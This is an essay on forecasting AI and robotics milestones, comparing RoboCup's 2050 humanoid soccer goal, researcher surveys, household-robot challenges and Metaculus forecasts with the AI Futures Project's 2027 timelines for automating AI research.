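RoboCup's founders chose the middle of the century by analogy. According to RoboCup, it took 50 years to get from the Wright brothers' first aircraft to the Apollo moon landing, and another 50 to get from the first digital computers to Deep Blue, so a humanoid soccer team should need about as long. The Wright brothers actually flew 66 years before Apollo 11 landed, in 1903 and 1969, and 66 years from 1997 would be 2063. Both examples are successes, so they can't show how often such projects fail or run late. The date makes more sense as a target to attract researchers than as a forecast.

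To meet the goal, fully autonomous humanoids have to beat the latest World Cup winners under the official FIFA rules. The founders also set an easier first goal, teams that play "reasonably well with modified rules". RoboCup's committees have pursued the larger goal by gradually removing the modifications. They review the rules every year and draw up roadmaps for the next five to ten. Gerndt, Seifert and colleagues (2015), in *Humanoid Robots in Soccer*, trace the early changes, and the last row is this year's exhibition match:

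| Year | What the smaller humanoids did |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Balanced on one leg and took penalties, many of them by remote control or attached to a cable |
| 2005 | Played two against two |
| 2008 | Played three against three |
| 2014 | Played four against four on a field of 9 by 6 metres |
| 2015 | Moved from carpet to artificial grass |
| 2026 | Played eleven against eleven on a field of 22 by 14 metres |

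In 2013, RoboCup's trustees complained that the leagues were making small improvements instead of working toward the 2050 goal. The Humanoid League responded by raising the size limit for its smallest robots by half. Scores are a poor measure of progress. Average goals should fall when the rules get harder and then recover, but Gerndt and colleagues found only a weak connection between scores and rule changes.

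The field grew from 54 to 308 square metres between 2014 and 2026, doubling about every five years. At that rate it would reach full size around 2048, almost exactly on schedule. But people choose the size of the field, and robots can play badly on a large one, so the trend reflects planning more than the robots' ability.

### The gap between robots and human players

Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024), in *The human in the loop*, compared Usain Bolt's top speed of 44.72 kilometres an hour with the 9 kilometres an hour reached by ASIMO, the fastest motor-driven humanoid they knew of. The comparison soon went out of date. By July 2026, humanoids had beaten a human half-marathon record, according to The Next Web. If this was the men's world record of about 57 minutes, the robots averaged more than 22 kilometres an hour.

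Running along a road is much easier for a robot than playing soccer at the same speed. Wang and colleagues' robot kicked less reliably when the ball rolled faster than half a metre per second, which is slower than walking pace.

Robots have also become sturdier. When Rossi and colleagues wrote, human-sized robots were so fragile that a person had to walk behind each one to catch it. Alessandra Rossi, a RoboCup trustee, explained in Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) that the handlers were gone by the 2025 competition. She played on a human team that beat that year's winning humanoids, although she found the robots "surprisingly fast".

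Physical contact between robots and people is a harder problem, because a robot strong enough to compete with a professional player could injure one. Industrial robots stop within milliseconds of hitting something, but a two-legged robot that stops mid-stride may fall on the person next to it. The Next Web reports that robots with a hard kick have already hurt bystanders at other events.

Humanoid robots also have less endurance than human players. In 2015, Gerndt and colleagues wrote that batteries limited humanoid games to two ten-minute halves, while people play two 45-minute halves.

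A robot victory might not settle the matter, because robots could win in ways that would impress nobody. Rossi and colleagues point out that a robot shaped like a goal could fill the goalmouth, and another could fire the ball from a cannon, without breaking any FIFA rule on the shape of players. They describe restrictions that Peter Stone and two colleagues proposed in 2010. The robots could not be much faster, stronger or more precise than people, and could communicate only through sounds that people can hear. Teammates would also need somewhat different abilities. Today's teams, which exchange thousands of radio messages per match, would have to change how they coordinate.

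The few available forecasts put the chance of success at about even. Stone, then RoboCup's president, called the goal "certainly plausible" in the BBC's *Can football-playing robots beat the World Cup winners by 2050?*, but would not bet much either way. In *When will robots win a game of association football* (2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for robots to beat professional players was December 2044, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 2036 to 2058. Only nine people had contributed, and a win over any professional team would count, so the forecast is weak evidence about beating the world champions. A linked question gave a 55 per cent chance that RoboCup would announce a win over professionals before 2050.

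In September 2026, 39 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 55 per cent chance that a humanoid robot would beat a professional in a penalty shoot-out before 2035 (*Will an anthropomorphic robot with artificial intelligence win in a football (soccer)*). A shoot-out leaves out most of what is difficult for robots, such as running with the ball, physical contact with opponents and lasting 90 minutes.

A team of robots that can only play soccer could still meet the 2050 goal. B-Human's current software has more than 100 separate components, and the rules don't require its successors to combine them into a general system.

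### What AI researchers expected in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 when AI would be able to do various tasks. For each task, the table shows the approximate year by which the median respondent thought success was as likely as not:

| Task | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Robots fold unfamiliar clothes, but slowly |
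| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets, on two legs | 2028 | Humanoids have beaten a human half-marathon record |
| Do as well as the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Models solve much harder problems |
| Routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2059 | AI systems prove new results at research level |

The laundry forecast was too optimistic, because robots are still several times slower than people at household jobs. But progress on laundry has come partly from π0.7, a single network that also does many other jobs.

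The forecast for the 5-kilometre race was close, and perhaps slightly pessimistic. In April 2025, the fastest humanoid in a Beijing half-marathon took about two hours and 40 minutes, an average of 8 kilometres an hour, and people had to change its batteries on the way. About a year later, robots had nearly tripled that speed. A half-marathon record doesn't prove that a robot can win over 5 kilometres. At the pace of the human half-marathon record, 5 kilometres takes about 13 and a half minutes, but the fastest people run it in less than 13, so a robot would have to beat the half-marathon record comfortably to win the shorter race. A race also tests only one skill, and a robot could win it without being able to pick up an object.

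The forecasts for mathematics were wrong by decades. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, solves nearly all of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. These are research-level problems, much harder than those in the Putnam competition.

Of the four tasks, the researchers expected laundry first, and it is now the one where machines most clearly fall short.

Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. They also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2016 and 2022 groups gave this a 50% chance of happening by about 2060, and the 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave it the same chance by 2047. But when asked about full automation of every occupation, the 2023 group gave a 50% chance only by 2116. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job too, so the two dates ought to be close. The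 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the question's wording, and that these surveys are poor guides to the exact date.

### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of 15 household challenges for humanoid robots and demonstrated them himself. The easier ones included opening a door with a round knob. Among the hardest were unlocking a door with a key and buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. He thought people were too impressed by robots that dance or play sports, when they want robots that can do laundry and cook.

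Holson expected robots to complete a few of the easy challenges within two months and the hardest within 12 to 18 months. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 challenges in about three months, with a robot that washed windows, spread peanut butter and used a dog-waste bag. A robot from another company, Sunday Robotics, rolled up matched socks.

In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explains where he went wrong. He had picked tasks, such as turning a key, that he thought would require a sense of touch, which most robots lack. Physical Intelligence's robots had no force sensors either, but they had cameras on their wrists. When a robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread giving way, so the network can estimate the force from the images. Holson was right about why the tasks were hard, but he had not considered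 that cameras could substitute for touch.

He had also doubted that language models would help robots. They could list the steps for making tea, but he thought that was easy compared with picking up the teapot and filling it. Vision-language-action models changed his mind about the underlying technology.

By Holson's description, this was something between one system doing 11 tasks and 11 separate systems, because the tasks shared a pretrained starting point but each needed hundreds of its own demonstrations. Holson thinks a different table, sock or lighting might be enough to make the robot fail. Each step towards wider use seems to take about ten times as much data, which turns days of recording into weeks or months.

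Holson used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six. He didn't cut the figure further because it can take many years to get from a successful video to a product. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024. His mistake about the demonstrations was large, but it is less useful for judging his forecast for home robots, which depends mainly on reliability and safety.

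### Winfield's prediction for 2029

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, made a broader prediction in Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014). He was replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had named 2029 as the year when machines would outsmart people. Winfield gave several reasons for doubt:

- Human intelligence includes emotional and social abilities as well as the logical kind that IQ tests measure.
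- Intelligence depends on a body, and nobody knew how to design a robot's body and mind together.
- An adult's intelligence takes years of development and upbringing.
- Faster computers are not enough, just as a heap of marble is not a cathedral without a design and builders.
- People can learn something, generalise it and apply it to completely different problems, which robots could not do.

He concluded that the problem would require entirely new theories and engineering methods, and that 15 years was too short to develop them.

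Winfield's deadline is still about three years away, so it is too early to judge his prediction. His reasons have only partly held up. His point about generalising was true of robots in 2014 and remains true of soccer policies, but GPT-6 Astra's range of abilities shows that it no longer holds for AI as a whole. Developers achieved that range largely by using more data and computing power, which mattered more than Winfield expected, though they also needed new network designs and training methods.

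The point about bodies has held up better. Robots still can't match people at most physical work. But engineers don't always have to design the body and mind together. For example, π0.7 folded shirts with robot arms on which nobody had recorded any folding.

Whether Winfield proves right may depend on the word "robots". A model in a data centre that outperforms people at intellectual work would be smarter than humans by many definitions, but he was writing about machines that also have bodies and social understanding. The abilities he listed can develop at different times, as they have so far.

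### Mathematics before soccer

AI has reached research-level mathematics, but the best humanoid soccer team still loses to a team of RoboCup participants. Most people would have guessed the opposite order, because nearly any child can play soccer and hardly anyone can prove a new theorem. One could have predicted this general pattern from Moravec's paradox, but not when AI would reach each skill.

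Forecasters who rank tasks by human difficulty assume that AI will master them in the same order as people, so that an AI that can do a hard task can already do the easier ones. The 2016 survey suggests that this assumption can make forecasts wrong by thirty years in one direction and several in the other. A forecaster who made it today would conclude from AI's skill at mathematics that robots must be about to master soccer, or from robots' weakness at soccer that AI can't really do mathematics.

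Even within software, the time a task takes a person is an unreliable guide to whether AI can do it. Researchers often measure AI by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that this horizon is about 20 times longer for software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than for a widely used set of tests. The forecast was about four times longer. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on the tests. If a model's horizon on the tests were 10 hours, it would be around 200 hours on the easily checked tasks and perhaps 4 on ordinary company work.

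AI has succeeded in mathematics partly because a computer can verify a formal proof exactly and a model can try again as often as necessary. But ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, since a computer can also easily tell whether a ball has crossed a line. Another difference is that a proof that passes the checker is valid everywhere. Soccer robots practise in simulators that don't match the field exactly, so a kick that works there may miss on real grass.

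Forecasters would therefore do better to consider how much data exists for a task, how easily a system can practise it, and whether success in practice carries over to real use. These criteria would have led them to expect progress in mathematics before soccer, but they are easier to apply with hindsight. In 2016, few people knew that training on text would produce a system that could reason about mathematics.

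### Several unlike tests for one system

One way to avoid reading too much into a single task is to require one system to pass several that have little in common. Metaculus has a long-running question of this kind about general AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, lists the four tests:

- Pass a two-hour conversation, including pictures and sound, with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine.
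- Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware.
- Answer at least 90 per cent of a large set of exam-style questions on average, with no subject below 75 per cent.
- Solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The system must also be "unified", so developers can't bundle a separate program for each test. It should be able to talk about its progress while building the car, for example. This condition excludes a soccer policy joined to a chess engine. It is less clear whether it excludes a language model that supervises a separate robot model, a setup that now produces some of the best results in robotics.

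The forecast has moved in both directions:

| When | Median date for general AI | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| After 10 November 2026 | April 2030 | – |

The latest date comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with about 1,900 forecasters, and the earliest from a Metaculus snapshot with about 1,500. Although the first and last medians are the same, the expected wait fell from about five years to less than three and a half. The median also moved three years and back in under two years, which shows how unsettled the estimate is.

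Manifold's copy, a far smaller market, gives an expected year of 2036. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Manifold's is an average over dates as late as 2100, and a small chance of a very late date raises an average much more than a median.

Assembling the model car is probably the main obstacle. Language models are strong at exam questions and programming, while Rivière and Denain classed furniture assembly as early research in February 2026. A related question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), has no robotics test. In October 2025 the estimate for that question was October 2027, more than five years earlier than the estimate for general AI. The Metaculus forecast for general AI may therefore largely reflect expectations about robot hands. Assembling the car is still an easier test than dependable housework, because one successful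 demonstration is enough.

### A forecast from the automation of AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on when AI will take over the work of improving AI, not on such physical tests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say AI becomes a *superhuman AI researcher* roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. On 10 November 2026, all of them predicted that this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, enough to automate all white-collar work. Less than three months earlier, the group member who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest had given only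 even odds of one before 2029.

The main cause of the change was a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the study. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

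Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Taking 80 per cent of a doubling on a multiplicative scale gives the same figure:

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$$

At a steady 1.7 times the old pace, a year brings 1.7 years' worth of progress. The forecast is so short because better AI should raise the pace further. One version of the group's model assumes that the pace was 1.2 times the old one in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. If it kept growing by the same proportion every six months, the following year would bring about two and a half years' worth of progress and end with the pace at 3.4 times the old one. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within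 a year.

Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of turning the evidence into a date:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in *research taste*, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
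| Extend the growing benefit from each point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of software that improves itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's main model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The six dates are close together, but they are not independent evidence, because most depend on data from Anthropic and several on METR's estimate. The last method is also weak because it keeps only the model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Even the group's most aggressive version of the model had given that less than a 4 per cent chance, so the method discards at least 24 of every 25 runs and keeps the most extreme ones. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly explain why the model had been wrong, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

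METR's estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. With the same 80 per cent share, 1.4 would mean that AI speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI is unusually strong, and outsiders can't easily check the rest. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

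In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their own scenario, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. But by November, they thought the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two findings concern different things, so both could be right.

The group has also changed its dates and methods often. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they admitted "huge weaknesses" in their earlier method, which depended on time horizons. Nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding. Frequent revision is reasonable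 when the evidence changes quickly, but forecasts that change this much in a year could easily change again.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the November update but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that the data are noisy and that, when growth is exponential, a small error in estimating how fast it is accelerating makes a large difference to the date. He also thinks that people who followed what the AI companies were reporting should have shortened their forecasts months earlier.

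None of the group's methods uses evidence about robots, and its definition of a superhuman AI researcher requires no physical skill. So expecting AI to automate its own research in 2027 does not contradict expecting robots to keep losing to the World Cup winners until the 2040s, unless automated researchers also greatly speed up robotics.
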